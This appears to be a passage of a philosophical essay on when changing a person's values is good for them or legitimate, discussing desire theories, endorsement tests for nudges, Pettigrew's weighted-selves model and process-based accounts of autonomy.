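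One objection is that people have preferences about their own preferences. Ann wants to be a pop star, and she also wants nobody to tamper with that ambition. Zinke answers that the machine could change the second preference first, so that Ann would no longer mind when it changed her ambition. This answer follows from the theory, but most people would think that removing Ann's objection makes the interference worse, which suggests that the theory leaves something out.

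Still, changing someone's desires is sometimes kind. In one of Zinke's examples, Ann is a teenager who wants to sing but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents would do well to interest her in painting or sport. Later, Ann wants to spend her honeymoon in the mountains and her husband wants to go to the sea. They can't afford both, so a friend would do them a favour by helping one of them to want what the other wants. Zinke therefore considers a rule that we should satisfy people's existing desires where we can, and change them only where we can't. The rule fits these examples, but she sees no way to justify it if satisfaction is all that matters. A satisfied new desire contributes as much as a satisfied old one, so any reason to prefer the old one would have to rest on something else, such as autonomy.

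Heathwood accepts more of the uncomfortable result. In his example, a billionaire offers someone a new life in a city they dislike, with friends they would not choose and a career that bores them. They could never see their present friends or family again, but a "complacency pill" would gradually make them want the new life and stop missing the old one. Heathwood believes he would be better off accepting, because more of his desires would be satisfied in the new life. He also says he would turn the offer down, and that this does not seem irrational, because people can have reasons to choose something other than what is best for themselves.

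This position is consistent, and it protects the desire theory as an account of welfare. It helps less if someone thinks welfare is the only thing that matters about a change of values. If they agree that the billionaire's offer would be better for everyone who took it, they can't also say there is a good reason to refuse. If they were choosing for a whole society, they would have to accept.

The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a similar case from the philosopher Richard Arneson, about a man who is married to Sam and devoted to his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove all these desires and leave him wanting only to know more about the world. Wanting knowledge is not a degraded desire, so worthless aims can't be the only thing that troubles people about the pill. A full calculation of welfare also has to include Sam's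 loss of a husband who loved him. But if Sam took the pill as well, neither would miss the other.

Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, argues against judging such changes either by the desires a person would have in each life or by the desires they have now. In one example, Paul has an artist's values and rates life as a struggling artist at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and life as a successful banker with a banker's values at 0.3. If he became that banker, he would rate the banker's life at 1. Judging each life by the values he would have in it makes banking better for him, but neglects his present interest in shaping what he will care about. Voorhoeve thinks this interest is central to human life, since part of loving someone or being committed to a cause is wanting to go on caring. Judging by his artist's values respects that interest, but if he became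 a contented banker, it would mean measuring his life by standards he no longer shared.

Voorhoeve suggests replacing both measures with a list of goods and conditions that people with many different ideas of a good life can recognise as valuable. Such a list could rule out Zinke's machine if it contained things like health and friendship, because people in terrible conditions would lack them however satisfied they were. It would help less with Paul's case, because he could have most of the goods on it either way. Parfit mentions John Rawls's example of a man who could make great progress in applied mathematics but prefers to count blades of grass. A list that included achievement would rank the mathematics higher, but people who cared little for achievement might ask why it was on a list meant to be acceptable to everyone.

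## Asking people before and after the change

A list of goods has to be acceptable to people who care about very different things, and the person whose values are about to change may reject it. We could ask that person instead. Under an endorsement test, a change of values is acceptable if the person who undergoes it approves of it, so nobody else has to decide what makes a life go well. Somebody still has to decide when to ask, because the answer can change. The reluctant father, for example, would have said no before he had a child and yes afterwards.

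### "As judged by themselves"

One version of the test comes from debates about nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2008 that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein explains that the aim is to improve people's welfare, and that their own judgements are good but imperfect evidence of it.

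Often people would give the same answer whether we asked them before or after the change. Edna, a professor in one of Sunstein's examples, thinks joining her university's pension plan is a terrific idea but never gets round to it. When the university starts enrolling staff automatically, she is glad. Jonathan is a harder case. He likes talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off, and then he can't imagine why anyone would do it. He approves of the outcome, but only after the warnings have changed what he wants.

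Mary has no view about health plans beforehand, and she comes to prefer whichever one she starts on by default, whether it is cheap and basic or expensive and comprehensive. Both defaults pass the test, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Sunstein accepts that whoever sets the default will have to consider directly which plan would be better for her, or find out what well-informed people tend to pick. The test would still rule out a plan that she ended up disliking.

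Sunstein admits that this may not be entirely comforting, and recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the hero comes to love Big Brother. He does so because he was tortured, but if we asked him only afterwards, we would have to count the change as a success.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find that the test gives no single answer about life-changing decisions, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, draws on their work to make a stronger objection, that a nudge can pass the test and still seem clearly wrong. In his Happy Parent case, a man would rather stay childless because he values his friendships, his volunteering and the money he can give away. He also knows that if he adopted a child, he would love the child so much that he would prefer being a parent. If the government nudges him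 into adopting, he will be glad afterwards, so the nudge passes. But the government will have steered him towards a life he didn't want, knowing that living it would make him want it.

### Approval beforehand

If we ask people before their values change, the change can't have caused their approval. Asking beforehand also leaves the decision with the person who has to make it. This is close to judging a change by present values, except that we take the person's actual answer rather than working out what they would say after ideal reflection.

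Before the change, people may not know what they are agreeing to or refusing. Parenthood and the other experiences that L. A. Paul calls transformative change what people care about and also teach them something that is hard to learn second-hand. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives her example of durian, a strong-smelling fruit. Friends may warn you that it smells like dead rats and that people either love it or despise it, but you still won't know which group you will belong to.

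In *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) also imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire, a humane one that drinks only the blood of well-treated farm animals. You would be immortal, fast and strong, but also undead. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they tell you it is the best thing ever. Unlike you, they know what it is like, and if you refuse, you are turning down something you can't properly imagine. But they are judging it as vampires, and you may not want to become someone who would agree with them.

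In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2015) doubts that parenthood is impossible to imagine. She argues that even if it is, a woman can decide rationally whether to have a child by relying on what other people tell her about the value of parenthood. Harman also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are thinking of how glad they are that their own children exist. One way round this is to ask them for details rather than a verdict. A mother can say how often she sees her friends, or what she thinks about when she is alone, without deciding whether parenthood was worth it. Such details make a person's approval better informed, but she must still decide whether to judge the life they describe by her current values or by the ones she would acquire.

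Requiring people's approval beforehand can also block changes that they are later right to welcome. A child who hates the piano at seven may be grateful at thirty that her parents made her practise. She would not have learned to play if they had needed her approval first.

### Gladness afterwards

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defends parents' decisions of this kind by appealing to "future-oriented consent." Parents who restrict their children are betting that the children will come to see that the restriction was wise. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, finds much to like in this idea. Howard argues that young children have few settled values, so their present wishes can't decide much, and that parents who think about what their child will come to endorse have to consider the child's attitudes as well as their own idea of a good life.

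But people can endorse terrible things. Howard retells a story about an old clown from the Fratellini family, who complained on French television that there were no good young clowns any more. He explained that when he was a child his father, "bless him", had broken his legs to make him walk comically. The father could have predicted this gratitude, since he might well have felt the same about his own upbringing, but that would not have excused him.

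Asking afterwards may also miss people who are no longer there to ask. In *Three Worlds Collide*, a quarter of Akon's crew kill themselves before the Superhappies begin changing humanity. A survey of contented humans a year later would leave out the people who hated the idea most. Real changes can have a milder version of this problem. Emigrants who can't bear their new country often go home, so those who remain give too favourable an impression of what emigrating does to people.

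### Where "I'll be glad I did it" goes wrong

People often decide to do something because they expect to be glad they did it. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should work, which seems sensible.

In Pettigrew's variant of Harman's example of a fourteen-year-old thinking of having a baby, a woman named Deborah wants a child and must decide whether to conceive now or in three months. She has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits, there is no such risk. She will love whichever child she has and won't wish she had had a different one, so if she conceives now, she will be glad she did. But it would be appalling reasoning to conclude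 from this that she should conceive now.

It is tempting to say that Deborah's later gladness would be a mistake, because love has clouded her judgement. Harman thinks it would be entirely reasonable. A mother can admit that things would have gone better if she had waited and still, because she loves her daughter, prefer that her daughter exists. The error must come somewhere else, and it is easier to find if we write out the argument in full:

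1. If Deborah conceives now, she will later prefer to have done so, and that preference will be reasonable.
2. If she can foresee that she will reasonably prefer something later, when she will be no worse placed to judge it, then she should prefer it now.
3. So she should now prefer to conceive at once.

Harman rejects the second step. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs. If I know that tomorrow, with better evidence, I will reasonably believe that it rained in Lima today, I should probably believe it already, because beliefs should be true and the truth about today's weather won't change overnight. What it is reasonable to prefer can change, though, because it depends partly on whom a person loves. Deborah's later preference will rest on her love for a particular child who does not exist now, so she doesn't yet have the reason that will justify her gladness.

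Another diagnosis is that the argument could be used to defend either choice, since Deborah will also be glad if she waits. Harman agrees that this shows the argument is flawed, but not that it identifies the flaw. People who expect to be happy with either of two options often conclude that both are reasonable. That conclusion would be false here, because conceiving now would not be reasonable for Deborah.

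Harman still thinks predicted gladness is usually a good sign. She will be glad to have worked on her paper because working on it is the better option. The prediction stops being good evidence when the gladness would be unreasonable or would come from misleading evidence, attachment to somebody, or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. This last condition matters most when values change. Harman imagines deciding whether to join the Army Reserves in peacetime. She now doesn't mind being a bit lazy and likes her tendency to challenge authority. The army would make her tougher and more respectful, and she would come to value those traits. Harman thinks this prediction gives her no good reason to join, though many people would find it persuasive.

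That seems right about respect for authority, which she doesn't want more of now. But she also expects to become better at taking care of herself. If she already wishes she were better at this, she has a reason to join, and the fact that she would be glad later adds little to it.

### Approval at both times

Happy Parent and Deborah would both fail a test that required approval before the change as well as after it. So would the young clown, who presumably didn't want his father to break his legs. The test sounds fair because approval at one time can't override disapproval at the other. Its obvious drawback is that the reluctant father would fail it too, along with anyone who comes to love something they once dreaded.

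Pettigrew's more surprising objection is that a change can pass the test both before and after it happens and still be a bad idea. In Unhappy Parent, a man is again deciding whether to adopt. The numbers show how much he values each life, all on the same scale.

| When he is asked | Life as a parent | Life without children |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 128 | 120 |
| After adopting | 12 | 8 |
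| After deciding not to adopt | 128 | 120 |

Before he decides, the man slightly prefers being a parent. If he adopts, he will still prefer it, by 12 to 8, so he approves of adopting at both times. But he will value his life as a parent at only 12, whereas if he stays childless he will value that life at 120 and feel a slight regret. Pettigrew thinks it would surely be better for him to live with the regret. If we ask only which life he prefers at each time, we miss how far his view of his own life has fallen. Bykvist's emigrant, who would be happier abroad but would always prefer the village, presents the same problem in reverse.

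The objection depends heavily on assuming that 12 and 120 are on the same scale. After adopting, the man gives low scores to both lives. Perhaps his life has become much worse, but perhaps parenthood has made him score everything more harshly. If so, he has lost much less than it seems from the numbers, and his preference for being a parent should count for more.

### Pettigrew's weighted average

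Pettigrew's own solution builds on his idea that a person is a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self decides how much weight each self gets, then takes the weighted average of their ratings of each option. The person should choose the option with the highest average.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew gives the example of Aneri, who can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity a little more than self-direction. Police work would frustrate her as she is now, because it would leave her almost no room for self-direction. But people's values tend to adjust to their jobs, and police training would probably make her value conformity more.

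| Whose rating | Police work | Conservation work |
|---|---|---|
| Aneri now | 3 | 5 |
| Aneri later, if she joins the police | 10 | 1 |
| Aneri later, if she joins the council | 3 | 5 |

The score for each job counts only the selves who would exist if Aneri took that job. The score for police work combines her present rating of it, 3, with the rating she would give it as a police officer, 10. Both ratings for conservation are 5, so its score is 5 whatever the weights are. The calculation leaves out the rating of 1 that she would give conservation as a police officer, because that self would never exist if she joined the council. For simplicity, it also leaves out her past selves.

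If Aneri gives her present and future selves equal weight, police work scores (0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 10) = 6.5, and she should join the police. If she gives her present self 80 per cent of the weight, police work scores (0.8 × 3) + (0.2 × 10) = 4.4, and she should choose conservation. The answer changes when her present self's weight is five-sevenths, or about 71 per cent.

The method handles Unhappy Parent well. If the present self gets three-quarters of the weight, adopting scores 99 and staying childless scores 120. The result for Happy Parent is less comfortable. He now values parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12, but as a parent he would value parenthood at 128. With the same weights, adopting scores 38 and staying childless scores 12. Staying childless would score higher only if his present self got more than 29/30 of the weight. So under Pettigrew's revised test, which uses these averages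 in place of the man's simple preferences before and after, the government may nudge him into adopting. Pettigrew revised the test because this same nudge seemed wrong at the start.

Pettigrew accepts that nudges of this kind are sometimes legitimate, but only if the government knows what weights the man has set. If he hasn't set any, it needs strong evidence that he would set them in a way that favours the nudge. Governments will rarely know this. The restriction makes the result easier to accept, though it would not reassure someone who thinks the man's present wish to stay childless should have decided the matter.

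Pettigrew also explains Deborah's mistake differently from Harman. When we predict which choice we will be glad we made, we compare both options from the standpoint of one future self. Pettigrew thinks we should instead compare how much each future self would value the life it actually leads. He imagines a cafeteria with two set menus. One starts with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then serves the sorbet. The other starts with a pill that makes you hate sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, and then serves the ice cream. Whichever menu you choose, you will prefer the ice cream to the sorbet, but the first menu is plainly better because you will love what you eat. Pettigrew supposes that Deborah would value life with either child equally once she had that child, so her present preference for waiting decides the matter.

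This gives the right answer, but perhaps only because of the particular ratings used. Suppose caring for a child with a terrible prognosis would make Deborah's love a little stronger. She now rates life with that child at 2 and life with the healthy child at 10, but would later rate them at 100 and 90. If her present and later ratings count equally, conceiving now scores 51 and waiting scores 50, so on this approach she should conceive now. Harman's explanation doesn't have this problem, because on her view the strength of Deborah's later love is irrelevant. Pettigrew could reply that he is asking only what is best for Deborah, and that conceiving now may still be morally wrong.

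### Setting the weights and the scale

Aneri's choice depends on the weights, so she needs a way to set them. Pettigrew thinks she owes each of her selves some weight, unless that self's values are morally abhorrent. Beyond that, she may give more weight to selves she feels close to, for instance because they share her memories and convictions.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that Pettigrew's theory sets no rational limits on the weights people give their different selves, except that the weights must add up to one. She discusses Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign, but expects that after he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, because he is closer to his present self than to his retired self.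 By the same reasoning, Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and expects to become charitable later, should commit herself to the portraits. Burri thinks it would be at least as reasonable for Fernanda to give more weight to her later self, whose values are morally better.

Pettigrew's theory can allow this, since it isn't meant to list everything that bears on the weights. But then a moral judgement largely determines the weights, and people who disagree about which values are better will disagree about them. Burri doesn't think any rival decision theory does much better. Still, the weighted average is more useful for showing how much a choice depends on the weights than for making the choice. If Aneri is sure she cares about her present and future selves roughly equally, she doesn't need to settle the exact weight, because any figure below 71 per cent leads to the same choice.

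A separate difficulty is that two selves' ratings may be on different scales. Pettigrew measures how much someone values an outcome by the risks they would take to get it. If Aneri is indifferent between police work for certain and a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of her best outcome and a 70 per cent chance of her worst, then police work sits 30 per cent of the way up her scale. This method fixes how one self's ratings compare with each other, but not how they compare with another self's. Averaging two selves' ratings without checking that their scales match would be like averaging Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures. If the police officer's 10 corresponded to a 5 on Aneri's present scale, police work would score only 4 with equal weights, and she should choose conservation after all.

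Pettigrew rejects one proposed solution, which is to assume that everyone's worst outcome is equally bad for them and everyone's best is equally good. Suppose Michael keeps thinking up more horrifying possibilities. Each new one becomes the bottom of his scale and raises everything else on it, so he would apparently value lemon ice cream more every time he imagined a worse torture. The economist John Harsanyi suggested instead that we imagine being each person in turn and compare. This might work for someone deciding whether to move to the next town, but if Paul is right about transformative experiences, it will fail for the choices where we most need it.

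Another proposal is to line up the two selves' scales using fixed points, which are outcomes that matter equally to both. A bad toothache and a good night's sleep would probably matter as much to Aneri after police training as before. Pettigrew concludes that none of the standard proposals works for one person's different selves, but that a closely related method, which matches intervals on the two scales, does. Such comparisons are easier when most of a person's values stay the same. If someone changed as thoroughly as a human who became a Superhappy and no longer felt pain, it would be hard to find anything that mattered as much to them as before.

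### Selves that somebody else has made

Suppose a woman rates her independent life at 5 and life as a devoted servant at 0. An employer can give her a drug that would make her love being a servant. If she gives her present self's ratings three-quarters of the weight, the servant's life scores higher once her drugged self rates it above 20. The employer could therefore strengthen the case for drugging her just by using a stronger drug.

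Pettigrew's exception for abhorrent values doesn't help, because there is nothing abhorrent about enjoying being useful. He suggests another safeguard when he discusses Fernando, which is to give a future self less weight the further its values are from the present self's, so that it can't win just by being extreme. This would limit what the employer could achieve, but it would also count against the adoptive father who comes to value his child enormously, since his values have moved just as far. If we want to discount the drugged servant and not the father, we have to consider how each acquired their new values as well as whether they approve of the result.

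The philosopher John Rawls thought approval produced in this way was irrelevant. He considered a psychiatrist who uses something like shock therapy to make a patient give up one philosophical belief for another. The patient may later sincerely endorse both the new belief and the treatment, but Rawls didn't think this could justify what the psychiatrist did. Howard thinks Rawls has a point, because the psychiatrist defends the treatment by saying the patient will be glad of it, when she will be glad only because she had the treatment.

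Howard thinks Rawls nevertheless reaches this conclusion too quickly, because all our values have causes, and other people caused many of them. The important question is whether the patient can now give reasons for her approval that don't just lead back to the treatment. This distinction helps with piano lessons, since an adult can explain what she loves about music without mentioning her parents, but it helps less against a skilful manipulator, who could supply the patient with reasons along with the belief.

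### When the answers before and after disagree

Howard suggests also asking how a person would feel if the change didn't happen. Someone too shy to sing at a karaoke night may know that she will be glad if she sings and sorry if she doesn't. Nerves make her reluctant now, but she would later favor singing whether or not she had done it, and that is a good enough reason to sing.

When values change, it is particularly useful to ask also whether people would have regretted not changing. A man who has a child and is glad may be glad only because fatherhood changed him. But if he would also have regretted staying childless, fatherhood can't have caused that regret, because he would never have become a father. The approval of people who have changed is much better evidence when people who could have changed, and didn't, wish they had.

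Often both later selves will be content, as Happy Parent's would. Harman and Howard discuss hearing parents who must decide whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that would give him some hearing. If they refuse it, he will probably grow up glad that they did, because being deaf will have shaped his friendships and character, but he will probably also be glad if they agree to it. Harman thinks the parents should choose the implant, and Howard isn't persuaded that a deaf life is worse. But they agree that the parents can't settle the matter by predicting that their son will be glad. Howard adds that this doesn't make the two choices equally good. The parents have to decide on other grounds, such as how well he will be able to communicate.

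Sometimes a person will regret either choice. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, has been planning a novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would find the book disappointing and wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it. She can't avoid regret, but it matters how bad each disappointment would be, and she might mind a mediocre book much less than an unwritten one.

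Disapproval afterwards is usually more informative than approval. When people's values change, their opinions tend to shift to fit the lives they now lead, so we should expect some contentment whether or not the change was good for them. People who still object after adopting the new values do so despite that tendency. Testimony from a million contented converts would therefore be weak evidence in favor of the Superhappies' offer. It would be more informative if some converts wanted their pain back, or if humans who had escaped the offer came to wish, after years of ordinary grief, that they had taken it.

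## Judging a change by how it came about

The drugged servant and the adoptive father both come to love lives they would once have refused, so we can't use their approval to decide which change to worry about. A more obvious difference is that her employer drugged her, while he grew to love a child by looking after one. Perhaps nobody can judge new values from a neutral standpoint, but people may still be able to judge how someone came to hold them. On this view, a value change is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever the new values are. The term "legitimate" comes from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate because it won a fair election and still govern badly.

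### Three ways to come to love jazz

Ammann argues that people's values really do change, then compares three people who all end up loving jazz. Daniel falls asleep when a friend takes him to a concert, but he suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts, and eventually he loves jazz as much as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation system starts offering videos about it. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed and has begun going to concerts and reading books about it.

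Most people would say something went wrong in Elsa's case but not in Daniel's. They both love jazz, so that can't be the problem. Ammann's explanation is that Daniel directed the change himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult then exploited her psychological weaknesses until she could no longer direct what was happening to her. Finley's case is mixed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to appreciate jazz either, and the company behind the videos cared mainly about money. Systems like the company's can also make watching compulsive, which leaves people less able to stop and think. Ammann therefore allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

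The power to stop a change is useful only while a person still has enough of her old values to use it. By the end, Elsa may be free to leave and never listen to a saxophone again, but she won't want to. To use that power earlier, she has to know that a change is under way.

One reader objected that people can reasonably begin some changes they can't stop halfway, like crossing a hanging bridge where stopping in the middle would be dangerous. Parenthood is rather like this, since the reluctant father could not have undone it when he noticed himself becoming dull. Ammann found the objection somewhat persuasive and agreed that people are sometimes better off for having committed themselves. Perhaps the criterion could count freely deciding to give up control for a while as a form of control. But that decision has to be reasonably well informed, which is difficult with a transformative experience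 like parenthood.

### Reasons grasped only in part

Even Daniel may be less in control of the change than he seems. He doesn't love jazz yet, so that love can't be his reason for listening. If he listens to please his friend, he is acting on a value he already has, and the love of jazz is a side effect.

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks there is another possibility, which she calls aspiration. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), she contrasts it with self-cultivation, in which people change themselves to suit values they already have. She did this when she stopped being a vegetarian after visiting relatives in Hungary. She already valued hospitality, and refusing their food made her a bad guest, so she even tried to enjoy the meat. Her doctorate in classics was an example of aspiration. When she began it, she could have said only something vague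 about wanting a fulfilling life, but she worked through thousands of pages of translation and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome and speak Latin there. The value of the work gradually became clearer to her. She later switched to philosophy, so she was evidently still able to change course.

In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argues that people in this position act on a special kind of reason. They act for the sake of something whose value they know they can't yet fully appreciate. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class partly for the grade. She may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. But unlike a classmate who wanted only the grade, she would refuse any way of getting it that didn't also help her appreciate music.

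If Callard is right, a person can rationally acquire a new value without deriving it from an old one, which Ullmann-Margalit had doubted. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, agrees that people do this but sees no need for a special kind of reason. He gives the example of running, which he used to detest, though he liked being outdoors and clearing his mind. As he got fitter, running became easier, and he noticed pleasures he had missed, such as a sense of control over his fatigue. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and they changed gradually until he loved running for its own sake.

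This account seems simpler, and it doesn't weaken the case for judging changes by their process. On either account, the learner responds throughout to what look like reasons, whereas the cult's drugs would work on Elsa whether or not jazz had any merit.

### Whether the person would have resisted

Few people set out to acquire their values as deliberately as Daniel does. Most pick them up from family, friends and surroundings, and as Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, points out, nobody's will blossoms out of nowhere. The philosopher John Christman therefore needs a test that allows for outside influence. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions. Roughly, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire, which for Christman can include a value, if:

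1. they did not resist its development when they attended to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended;
2. their lack of resistance did not depend on anything that inhibits self-reflection;
3. their reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Finley would probably pass if a clear explanation of the recommendation system would have made no difference. Elsa fails if the drugs explain why she didn't resist. Christman does not rule out any method in advance, because he thinks for any strange process, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants to form her choices that way. A woman who asked a hypnotist to help her enjoy jazz might therefore pass, which seems right.

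The result depends on which version of the person we imagine paying attention. Before the cult influenced her, Elsa would have objected to its methods, but afterwards she might be grateful for them. Christman's original test concerns the period when the desire was developing. According to Weimer's *Beyond History* (2009), Christman later asked instead whether a person who reflected on how a desire arose would feel alienated from it. Weimer objects that the person's present state of mind determines the answer. If the cult had been thorough enough, Elsa could study every detail of what it did to her and feel no alienation.

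A good history may not be enough either. Weimer retells Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict to study addiction from the inside. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous, but she can't get rid of the craving she freely acquired. This supports Ammann's emphasis on being able to change course, and suggests that people need some of that ability after the change as well as during it. For Mele, being unable to shed a desire counts against a person's autonomy only if they rationally judge that it would be best to shed it. A stricter requirement, that people can drop any value at will, would be too much, since hardly anyone could stop loving their children.

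### Ann and Beth

Mele's best-known example concerns two equally talented philosophers (quoted at length in McKenna 2012, *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*). Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Beth cares about many things more than philosophy, for reasons she has refined over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When ordinary persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and brainwashers to erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's.

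Beth is surprised by her new enthusiasm and decides that she must have grown tired of her old life. When she reflects on her values, she endorses them as fully as Ann endorses hers. But only Ann seems to live this way freely. Since the two women now have the same values and the same capacity to reflect on them, Mele concludes that the difference must lie in their histories. On his account, the brainwashers wronged Beth by bypassing her ability to assess and revise her own values, and by leaving her with new ones that she couldn't in practice shed. If the dean had won her over with a good argument, he would have relied on that ability.

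Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* explains that philosophers disagree about why people like Beth seem unfree. Some think we are responding to a lack of ultimate control, and others to damage to the person's psychological capacities. Damage could explain what is wrong in Elsa's case if the drugs left her confused, but Beth's mind works as well as Ann's. A lack of ultimate control would wrongly make Daniel unfree too, because he didn't choose the curiosity that sent him back to the concert hall. Mele's idea of bypassing a person's judgement fits these cases better.

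It also helps with Happy Parent, whom the government nudges into adopting. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) describes a harsher version that relies on subliminal messages and emotional blackmail, and thinks such pressure seems incompatible with the man's autonomy. We can say the government bypassed his judgement when it got him to adopt. But his love for the child presumably grew in the usual way, and the government's conduct gives him no reason to distrust it.

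### Frankfurt's view that history does not matter

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt thinks that whether Beth acts freely, and whether she is responsible for what she does, depends on the present structure of her will and not on her history. An addict who hates his craving may not be responsible for giving in to it, but one who wholeheartedly wants it to move him has made it his own. Frankfurt applies this even when a manipulator has replaced someone's whole character, because "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". Circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and he sees no reason to care whether they are natural forces or other people's designs.

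McKenna does not commit himself to Frankfurt's view, but he supports it with the example of Suzie Instant. A god creates her as a healthy thirty-year-old with firm values and false memories. The god also creates Suzie Normal as a single cell. She grows up in the ordinary way and at thirty happens to be exactly like Suzie Instant. They face the same choice and make it for the same reasons. If Suzie Normal acts freely, it seems arbitrary to deny that Suzie Instant does just because she was created as an adult. Beth's present state of mind could be just like Suzie Instant's, so perhaps Beth acts freely too.

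In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) reaches a similar conclusion about a nastier version of the case, in which manipulators turn Beth into a psychological copy of the murderer Charles Manson. If she then hurts someone out of malice, Talbert thinks others can reasonably blame her, because blame is a response to ill will and her ill will is real.

In *Moral Responsibility* (2025), Mele appeals to the opposite intuition. If manipulators gave a ruthless killer's values overnight to a woman who had worked hard to become kind, it would be hard to hold her responsible for what she did the next morning. Mele can say this without deciding about Suzie Instant, because he requires only that people lack a certain kind of bad history, not that they have a good one, and Suzie Instant had no earlier values for anyone to erase.

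Frankfurt may be right about responsibility, but that wouldn't undermine the view that we should judge changes in values by how they came about. As McKenna notes, drawing on the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, we can hold the new Beth responsible for her actions and still think that the dean wronged her. That wrong is what matters when we ask whether the change should have happened.

Frankfurt's emphasis on what people are now is more helpful once the damage is done. If the dean repented and offered to have the brainwashers secretly restore the old Beth, the new Beth would probably be horrified, and the brainwashers would be bypassing her judgement a second time. The way a change came about can be a good reason to prevent it, even if it isn't a good enough reason to reverse it.

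### Children, who never agreed to their values

Small children have too few settled values to consent to new ones, so parents have to instill values without their consent. If every value that began this way were illegitimate, adults would have few legitimate values to draw on when they reflect.

Callard accepts that parents and teachers can be mainly responsible for a young child's education. They understand what the lessons are for, and the child goes along out of trust, compulsion or enjoyment. But she thinks this role is temporary. She thinks it would be offensive to claim to know better than her university students what a flourishing life would be for them. She remembers a teacher who often replied to her remarks with just "Another sentence", so that she had to find out what else she thought.

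This suggests judging an upbringing partly by whether it leaves children able to question it. Parents who take their daughter to church every week and answer her doubts honestly are shaping her values, but she can reconsider them as she grows up. If they teach her that doubt is wicked and keep her away from anyone who might encourage it, they are doing something closer to what the cult did to Elsa. Most upbringings fall in between, and Ammann thinks the account still needs to be tested on parenting and education.

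A child's earliest values are hard to judge by how they came about. Mele imagines manipulators giving Mickey, a very nice little boy, the values of a rascal while he sleeps. The next morning Mickey is gleefully unkind to someone. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame him, partly because Mickey had already learned from the consequences of his behaviour and so played a small part in forming his old values. Mele's opponents think that a child's first values are a matter of luck however they arise, and that what matters is whether those values are so objectionable that they impair the child's moral abilities. If these opponents are right, we can't judge the earliest stage of upbringing by its process alone.

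### A button that would make everyone peaceful

Suppose someone could press a button that made everybody in the world opposed to war. Ammann accepts that this would be illegitimate, unless the button started a process that everyone involved could back out of. Rejecting the button would be a serious loss, since wars also kill people who never agreed to them, and most people would presumably be glad of the peace. Ammann concedes that insisting on legitimacy means missing some changes that would be good from several points of view, but fears that giving it up would risk much worse outcomes.

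That fear seems reasonable. Anyone who could make the world peaceful overnight could probably make it obedient, and obedient people might be just as glad. A rule against both buttons protects people even when the person with the button has bad motives or a foolish idea of peace. This is a reason to have a general rule, but it doesn't show that pressing the button would be wrong if we knew that it would work as promised and that the alternative was nuclear war.

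Many people would probably press it then. They could still think the change was illegitimate, but they would be weighing that against the lives it saved. To do so, they would need some idea of how good it is for people to become peaceful, and looking only at the process was attractive because nobody had to judge the new values.

### Free changes for the worse

Imagine a man who suspects that a racist movement has understood something he has missed. He reads its books for months and goes to meetings he is free to leave. Nobody threatens or drugs him, and he gradually comes to despise some of his neighbours. His route looks much like Daniel's, so by Ammann's criterion the change seems legitimate.

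Callard can deny that this man is aspiring to anything. In *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, a chapter of her book on aspiration, she treats aspiration as learning to grasp a value, and argues that nobody can learn what isn't there. If there is nothing valuable about being a gangster, nobody can aspire to become one. The same reasoning is sensible for hatred, but it means that we have to judge the new value before we can tell whether someone aspired to it. Her account therefore can't settle a dispute between people who disagree about whether the value is good.

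Ammann can reply that legitimacy was never meant to show that a change is good. People can freely acquire bad values, just as voters can freely elect a bad government. The man's neighbours may argue with him and stop him from harming them, but they should not have him brainwashed. The distinction is useful in a society whose members disagree about how to live, because they can use it to decide which ways of changing one another's minds are acceptable.

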